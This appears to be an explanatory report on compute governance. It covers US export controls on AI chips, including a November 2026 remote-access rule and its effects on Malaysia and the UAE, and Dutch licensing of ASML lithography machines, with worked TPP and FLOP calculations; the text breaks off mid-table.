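# Compute governance regimes and national control over chips and training runs

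## How control over AI computing power is divided between states

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, comes almost entirely from specialised chips. A few mostly American companies design these chips, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and five American companies own most of the world's stock of them. A government elsewhere that wants to build or restrain an AI industry therefore depends heavily on what other governments allow.

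The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, the European Union regulates models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, and researchers have proposed treaties to cap that amount. Each of these is a compute regime, meaning a set of rules that reaches across borders and governs access to chips, compute or large training runs.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

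An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplications and additions that run in parallel. Analysts usually convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and a single frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands.

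The chips work together in data centres, which supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, occupy a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which developers use data to produce a model. Running the finished model for all its users takes more compute in total than training it. But a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, so rules about compute can regulate the training of large models much more effectively than any particular use of them.

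### Why governments can regulate compute at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated.

Large AI data centres can be detected because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The database behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* tracks construction through satellite images and public permits, and 13 large American sites in it account for about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025. Outsiders who find a data centre still need reports from its owner or an inspection to learn what the chips are computing. Sastry and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that a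 developer might hide a data centre underground or spread one training run over many sites.

Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it by disconnecting it from the network or cutting its power, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, because anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it for free. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

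Regulators can also count chips and measure their specifications. They can check the hardware in a building fairly well, but it is harder to check how much computation went into a particular model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

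These first three properties would help any government police the data centres on its own soil. Only concentration gives one government power over another, and though the market is concentrated now, it may not stay that way. Ansari thinks the window in which concentration makes hardware controls workable is already narrowing.

### The supply chain and the states along it

A stage with so few suppliers that the state controlling it can restrict everyone else is a chokepoint. The AI chip has several.

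*Design.* Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and three other American companies, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the rest. The United States has authority over these companies and exercises it through the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences. A 2018 statute lets the bureau regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A sale between two companies in the same Asian city can therefore need a licence from Washington. China has authority over Huawei, the main designer outside this group, whose chips were roughly 6% of those sold in 2025.

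Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the smallest circuits, which have features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and the Dutch government decides whether it can export them.

*Fabrication.* Nvidia and most other designers send their blueprints to TSMC, whose plants are mainly in Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits TSMC with making almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan has ordinary jurisdiction over the factories there and over the people who trade in their products. In the summer of 2026, its authorities indicted nine people over servers smuggled to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The United States also regulates this stage. Under its export rules, a foreign manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip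 is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can prove otherwise, for instance with a performance statement from a designer the Bureau has approved. TSMC is also building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which will bring other governments into this stage.

*Memory.* High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in late 2025 a shortage of it was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production. Two of the three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so South Korea has direct authority over them. The third, Micron, is American. In December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the United States placed this memory under export control and added two "foreign direct product" rules, through which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology.

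Once chips are installed in a data centre, the host state (the country where the data centre stands) has a government's usual powers over land, electricity, permits and taxes. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They rent cloud capacity, sometimes from a data center on another continent, and state authority over this stage is the least settled. The country where the data center is located can regulate its operator. The United States used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, but in November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access that departs from that advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the change as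 an apparent expansion of the issuing agency's authority.

No state controls every stage of the supply chain for leading-edge chips. The United States comes closest because it has direct authority over chip design and claims legal jurisdiction over much of the activity at later stages.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have about 18%. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank newsletter that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the European Union's share at less than 5%. The newsletter is a thin source for an important number, but its figure is consistent with an earlier Epoch AI count of computing clusters, in which Germany, Japan and France were marginal.

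China's share is the hardest to establish. The same May 2025 count of clusters put it at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems, and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

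### Legal authority and practical control

Legal authority over compute is a state's power to make binding rules about chips and their use. Practical control is the ability to decide what the chips compute, or to switch them off. A state can have legal authority without practical control. American law forbade the shipments counted in the smuggling figures, but those chips are running in China.

For a data centre abroad, the split is less dramatic but more common. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia fills a building with Nvidia chips and rents them out. The United States may claim authority over the chips for as long as they exist. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that even chips already installed can need a new American licence if the operator starts using them differently. But American officials cannot enter the building and shut the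 chips down. The operator decides from day to day who may log in, and the host government can send inspectors or cut the power.

Washington can penalise the company and refuse the next shipment. This threat has force because chips age quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A host state that defied its supplier would keep its machines, but within a few years they would no longer be good enough for frontier training.

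Companies hold much of the practical control. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the United States can give them orders that apply to their operations worldwide. Other governments can regulate only what these companies do within their borders or sell in their markets.

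### Chip speed and total operations

Rules about compute use two easily confused quantities, the speed of chips and the total amount of computation that went into a model. The difference is roughly that between a car's top speed and the distance it has driven.

American export rules measure speed, as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a figure that already includes the doubling, so its TPP is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The strictest category of control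 begins at 4,800. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule did not change these parameters.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that it performs. This total equals the chips' combined peak speed multiplied by the running time and by the share of peak speed they achieve in practice.

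The American remote-access rule supplies a convenient example. It requires a licence when a data centre is to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) passes on a calculation by TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s, and the definition gives the same answer. Assume that the chips reach 40% of their peak and run for 90 days:

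- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips
- 750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second
- 90 days = 7.8 million seconds
- 3 × 10^17 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and more than twice the 10^24 FLOP above which one draft treaty would ban training. Without an American licence, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough compute to exceed the proposed treaty's limit in 39 days.

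A cap on speed limits total computation only if running time is also limited. The same 750 chips would pass the European threshold after about 13 months. The total also depends on numerical precision. Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, which leaves its TPP almost unchanged but roughly doubles the number of operations it performs in a given time. With 8-bit numbers, the 90-day run would come to about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

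### Four kinds of regime

The most common arrangement so far is extraterritorial control, in which one state applies its own rules abroad. American chip licensing is the leading example. The state that writes the rules can change them without asking anyone, and foreigners comply because they want the goods.

In a bilateral bargain, two governments exchange commitments, such as a steady supply of chips in return for safeguards against their resale. The weaker government has at least agreed to the terms, though how freely it agreed depends on whether it could have bought the chips elsewhere.

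Supranational law has more direct force within a state. Members of the European Union have given its institutions the power to make law that applies in every member state and binds even governments that voted against it. The EU's AI Act is one such law.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and that consent is hard to get. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites France's AI Commission, which objected that an American executive order on AI, since revoked, would reinforce American dominance by slowing development elsewhere. If an ally objects to another country's domestic reporting rules, a worldwide cap will meet much more resistance. A treaty also needs verification, so that each party can check whether the others comply.

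These arrangements can be compared by asking four questions. The first is which office grants the licence or moves the threshold, and whether the affected state has a vote there. The second is what the state has lost. A country that never made chips gives up no legal power when the United States restricts their sale, but it may lose the practical ability to train a large model. The third is what the state can still decide on its own, since most governments keep some tools, such as permits, taxes or purchases. The fourth is what happens when the state disagrees. A host government that dislikes an American licence condition can lobby or go without the chips. An EU member that loses a vote can challenge the law before the EU's Court of Justice, but must apply it in the meantime.

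## American chip licences and the data centres of Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) both host large data centres that run on American-designed chips, but neither has a vote on the American rules for those chips. A Malaysian company now needs an American licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, whereas Emirati government agencies and two Emirati companies can buy them without one. The UAE negotiated this access in 2025 and 2026. Malaysia had no comparable agreement when the United States introduced the licence requirement in November 2026.

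### How American law follows a chip abroad

American export law can apply to an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre even if the chip has never been in the United States. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and another company may build it into a server there and ship the server straight to Malaysia. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (2024), the United States claims jurisdiction over goods of American origin, goods leaving American territory, foreign goods with more than a small share of American content (generally 25%), and foreign goods made with certain American technology or equipment. The last of these claims, known as the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI chips, because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and software.

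In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this rule to advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The rule therefore still applies when a Chinese company buys through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. National Law Review (2026) notes that a controlled chip also remains under American jurisdiction after a manufacturer puts it into a foreign-made server.

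The rules also cover re-exports, such as sending a server on from Malaysia to Thailand, and in-country transfers, such as selling it to another company inside Malaysia. The November 2026 rule counts some changes of use as in-country transfers, so installed chips can need a new licence. The exporter must warn the buyer of this at the time of sale. WilmerHale notes that the licence requirement applies to anyone who has the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it.

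### The rule of November 2026

Accounts of BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, give different dates because it came out in stages. The press release is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection the next day and published it on 19 November, when it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The data-centre part already applied to new shipments when The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, reporting on a parliamentary session of 1 December, described it as yet to come. Data centres that were serving the restricted customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

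The rule uses the term "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". It classes even software that recommends products to shoppers as an SI tool, so the new term does not imply a higher level of ability.

*The data-centre test.* A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. These are Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself operates. The threshold equals 750 H100s, and the test looks at how much compute the restricted customers get, whatever the size of the data centre. Three invented cases show how it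 works:

- A data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. That is 12.8 million TPP, so further chips for the centre need a licence, although the Chinese customer uses only 8% of the capacity.
- Two data centres each rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company, and a network lets them share work as a single pool. Neither site exceeds the threshold, but BIS treats them as "linked data centers" and adds their capacity together, which gives 16 million TPP.
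- A small data centre rents all of its 400 H100s to one Chinese company. That is only 6.4 million TPP. BIS maintains, however, that its rule of October 2023 already required a licence for chips going to a centre where such a company uses more than half of the compute.

Suppliers must find out how a data centre vets its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A data centre that cannot or will not answer risks losing its supplies. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, interprets the rule as presuming that the supplier then knows of a prohibited use, while National Law Review describes the missing answer as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

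The checks extend beyond the direct customer. If a company in Singapore with no Chinese owners rents chips, trains a model and provides it to a firm in Shanghai, the compute may count as provided "for" the Shanghai firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

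One exception allows a data centre to provide compute for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping platform could use this exception for its recommendations, but not for a chatbot.

The test leads to a licence application, which BIS decides case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what BIS will consider, or what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days end.

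*Licences for five countries.* A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion (resale or transfer to prohibited users) higher than normal there. This raises the number of countries with such a requirement from about 40 to about 45. When reviewing an application, BIS takes into account how effective the country's export controls are and how well its authorities work with BIS. The American commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

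Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The data-centre test still applies to these companies, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without this licence but cannot rent large numbers of them to Chinese customers.

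Chip factories and packaging firms worldwide now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Designers from outside a list of favoured countries cannot be authorised. Holland & Knight singles out Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless they already have the separate approved status.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule formally ended BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips in every country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's location.

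Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could have bought chips without individual licences. Only ten of the 27 EU members were among them. Most other countries, including Malaysia and the UAE, could have expected licence approval up to a national cap. An exception for small orders would also have let a buyer receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year, equal to about 1,680 H100s. American companies with a general authorisation to build abroad would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

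Industry and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS never did. The repeal removes the national caps and the controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it does not restore the position before 2025. The rule would have limited how much compute Malaysia could acquire. Its replacement has no such limit, but it requires a licence for each purchase by a non-American buyer and restricts whom the finished data centre may serve.

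### Malaysia

Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud services accounted for RM123.5 billion (about S$38.5 billion) of approved investment, 35% of the national total.

Before November 2026, Malaysia focused its controls on chips leaving the country. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or ship them through Malaysia. (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates this requirement a year later.) The rule did not require anyone to register chips on arrival, and the government had no list of buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December. He has asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips, so that customs officials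 can track whether the chips are sent on to other countries.

The request shows how far the Malaysian government depends on Washington for information about its own territory. The new monthly reports will widen the imbalance, because BIS will learn from them who received chips in Malaysia under the American exemption and how many, while the rule does not provide the Malaysian government with a copy.

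Malaysia plans to gather its own information by writing into law the disclosure duties that Johari announced in November, and the digital ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. But companies will have to declare only chips subject to American export controls. If BIS changes its definition of a controlled chip, Malaysian companies' duties under Malaysian law will change too, without a vote in parliament.

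Customer data will be harder to collect than import data because many operators have signed confidentiality agreements. Colocation operators, which provide a building, power and cooling for other people's servers, may not know who ultimately uses the machines. In late November the trade ministry still had no details of the operators' customers in China.

#### What Malaysia can still decide

Malaysia can refuse to approve a data centre site, or approve it only if the tenants are disclosed. It can inspect servers at the border as they enter or leave. Company law lets it examine who owns or controls a local subsidiary, and the police are investigating Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed International. The government has also promised to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve firms on the American blacklist.

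A host country can also stop a data centre project or slow its growth by limiting its electricity supply, since a data centre cannot operate without a large grid connection. Such limits are much less useful for enforcing the American threshold. At 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, 750 chips draw slightly less than one megawatt before cooling. A Chinese customer just over the threshold would therefore account for about 1% of the power in a 100-megawatt data centre, and the electricity meter would not show who that customer was.

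Malaysia can use these powers to be stricter than the United States, but it has no authority to license an American-controlled chip that BIS refuses. It can no longer decide by itself which of its companies may build a leading data centre or which foreign customers they may serve.

#### Disagreement and its price

The Malaysian government has accepted the rule but contested details. It disputed an American statement that three newly blacklisted firms were Malaysian, saying only two were. It is also seeking clarification of the data-centre test before it issues an official notice to operators. But the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Defiance would be risky because, according to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could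 respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

In a report on 19 November, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the new rule would, in its worst case, lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes a six-month disruption to data-centre operations and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. The loss is the largest CIMB expects in South-East Asia, but it is small for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Data centres import much of their expensive equipment, so postponing a project reduces national output by less than the project's full price.

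The estimate covers a delay but not the possibility that developers permanently move later projects to another country. However, Amir said that Western companies dominate large-scale cloud computing in Malaysia, and many of them will qualify for the American exemption. The Malaysian analyst Royce Tan expects the damage to fall mainly on chip-heavy sites and colocation operators with Chinese customers.

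### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE started from a weaker legal position than Malaysia. The American rule of October 2023 included the UAE, but not Malaysia, among the countries that needed licences for advanced chips, although BIS presumed that it would approve most applications.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE signed an agreement on AI cooperation. The UAE promised to match investment at home with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States, and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary deal would allow the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, the leading Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

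Another American rule in July 2026 moved the UAE into a group of countries that BIS generally reserves for close allies and partners. BIS cited the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitments on sensitive technology. Membership would normally have removed the licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the list consists of Emirati government agencies, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42.

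The two Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS takes further action, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for a favourable opinion. Other private firms can also apply to join the list, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the procedure undefined and predicts limited near-term benefits for some of them. State-owned companies do not count as government agencies.

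The November 2026 rule left these arrangements in place. Holland & Knight lists the Emirati licence requirement among the rule's new measures, but Legal 500 describes it as a continuation of the July terms. The two countries now compare as follows:

| Buyer or use | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Licence, decided case by case | No licence |
| Local private company | Licence, decided case by case | Licence with a presumption of approval; none for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 |
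| American company | No licence, but monthly reports | No licence for eight named companies; a presumption of approval for others |
| Data centre providing over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence | Licence |

The UAE has obtained better terms that bring more compute onto its soil, but it still depends on American decisions. BIS can amend the American regulation that lists the UAE's approved buyers. If G42 and Core42 used their option to become American companies, the United States would have more authority over the country's main AI developer, and the UAE would have less control over the companies that run its compute.

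### Pax Silica

The UAE has also signed Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that the American State Department launched in December 2025. The signatories, which also include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel, pledge to cooperate on the whole chain from minerals to data centres, to reduce dependence on suppliers that could put pressure on them, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern".

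These are statements of political intent. The declaration does not guarantee its signatories any chips or exempt them from American licences. Singapore had signed it and still became one of the five countries with a new licence requirement, and Israel had signed it before BIS barred Israeli designers from authorised status. The UAE is treated better because of its own agreement with Washington and the rule of July 2026.

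### The case for the rule and the case against it

The argument for the rule is that earlier controls left a gap. From late 2023 a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it could apparently rent them in a neighbouring country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. If the controls are meant to limit how much compute Chinese developers have, it makes little sense to block chip shipments to China but ignore rentals in Malaysia.

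The estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China supports the licences for individual countries, though it does not show how many of those chips passed through each of the five countries. The licence requirement for large rentals may undermine these country licences. Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips when they could rent them lawfully, so restricting rentals makes smuggling more attractive. Preventing it depends heavily on the customs services of countries such as Malaysia.

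The main objection is that the rule creates two tiers of operators in the same place. An American cloud company can fill a building in Johor with Nvidia chips and file a monthly form, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licensing decision from Washington. The rationale for the exemption is that the United States can punish an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. But that difference does not hold in every case, and a Malaysian company with a spotless record still needs the licence. Over time, this unequal treatment could shift ownership of Malaysia's data centres towards American companies.

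The rule also pushes operators to choose between American chips and Chinese customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule does not ban American chips in allied countries, and an operator below the threshold can still use them while serving Chinese customers. But a large operator with important Chinese customers needs BIS's permission to keep them. Few operators could switch suppliers, because Huawei makes only about 6% of the AI chips sold. For now, most will probably keep the American chips and give up the Chinese business.

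The argument from rented access seems strong enough to justify some control on large rentals. The American exemption is harder to defend, because BIS could have offered the same terms to any operator that accepted equivalent reporting and inspection. The list of approved buyers in the UAE shows that BIS can assess foreign companies one by one.

### Disputed authority in Washington

The host countries deal with an American government divided over chip exports. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the agency to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that departments disagreed over whether to have the rule at all.

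BIS may also have lacked the power to issue parts of the rule. Congress gave the agency authority over exports of goods, software and technology, and renting out compute does not obviously fall under any of these. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

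BIS argues that it already had part of this power, because the words "for an entity" in its October 2023 rule covered chips in a third country when a Chinese company was their main remote user. It now advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. These claims are a problem for any data centre that relied on BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules.

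Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would limit the executive's discretion by requiring the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other adversaries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale, much as it can with major arms exports. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025 after President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The committee approved it in January 2026.

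Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act think that BIS has too little power over rented compute, while supporters of the AI Overwatch Act think that the executive has too much freedom to approve chip sales. Neither bill would give Malaysia or the UAE a say in these decisions.

Uncertainty about American policy is a problem for host countries because a data centre needs several years to earn back its investment. The policy on chips for third countries changed direction in January 2025, May 2025 and November 2026. Even the exemption for American companies may not be secure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president has recently talked about restricting the data centres that American companies operate abroad, though it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

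## The Netherlands and the export of chipmaking machines

Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates depend on American decisions because they buy chips. The Netherlands has more bargaining power because the most advanced chip factories depend on ASML's machines. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but American officials pressed it to adopt its main restrictions, and for almost ten months they did part of the licensing themselves. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would leave the Dutch government with much less control over those exports.

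### What the machines do

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Chemical treatment then fixes the pattern, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

feature size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the production process (0.3 is close to the practical limit). ASML's advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In these "immersion" models, a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, with a numerical aperture of 0.33 in the standard models. With k at 0.3, the results are:

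- DUV immersion: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

A factory without EUV machines can still print finer features by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. The patterns must line up to within a nanometre or two, and every extra exposure takes time and can add defects. Chinese engineers use this method to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, a factory needs twice as many wafers to produce the same number of usable chips.

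ASML has a monopoly only on EUV machines. Nikon in Japan also makes DUV immersion machines, so restricting their export requires both the Dutch and Japanese governments to act. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

Buyers of lithography machines still depend on ASML after the sale because the machines need constant maintenance, unlike AI chips, which run without further help from Nvidia. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, toolmakers keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate the machines and replace parts such as worn-out lasers. A government that can stop this work has some power over machines that China bought years ago.

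### Who decided each step

In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, under heavy American pressure. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, reports that the machine contained too little American technology for the United States to block the sale itself, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte. It also reports that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment and that the export licence lapsed. The newsletter is a weak source for what happened in private, but if it is right about the law, the United States could stop the sale only by persuading the Dutch.

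Chinese chipmakers then turned to DUV machines. On 1 September 2023, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for the NXT:2000i, an immersion model, and its successors. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* says the government decides each application separately. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the government partly revoked a licence for two newer models around the end of 2023, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

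The Dutch rules left out two older models, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i, which ASML had released in 2013 and 2015. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over them. Bora and Rueda (2025), in a policy brief on European export controls, write that American officials thought commercial interests were weakening Dutch resolve, as ASML's exports to China kept growing. BIS's decision caused an uproar in the Dutch parliament, partly because the government had updated its own controls only months earlier to accommodate the United States.

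The Netherlands took back licensing of these two models on 7 September 2024 by adding them to its own rules. ASML then applied to the Dutch government for export licences instead of BIS. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave security as her reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) names section 734.4(a)(3) of the US export regulations as the provision behind the change.

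### The American-content rule and its exception

ASML's machines contained too little American technology to reach the usual 25% threshold for American jurisdiction. Section 734.4(a)(3) removes this minimum for one class of machine, so that any controlled American content is enough. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out, the rule applies under three conditions:

- The machine has roughly the precision of the 1970i and 1980i. BIS measures this by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another, and the class runs from 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres.
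- The buyer will use the machine to develop or produce advanced chips.
- The country that first exported the machine does not have this equipment on an export control list.

The third condition lets other governments avoid the US control by adopting an equivalent one. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it does not need to add its own control if a country has an equivalent one. A footnote to the rule lists Japan, which has controlled the equipment since July 2023, and the Netherlands.

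The licensing authority for sales to Chinese companies therefore changed as follows:

| Machine | Before September 2023 | From November 2023 | Since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Netherlands | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion models | No licence needed | Netherlands | Netherlands |
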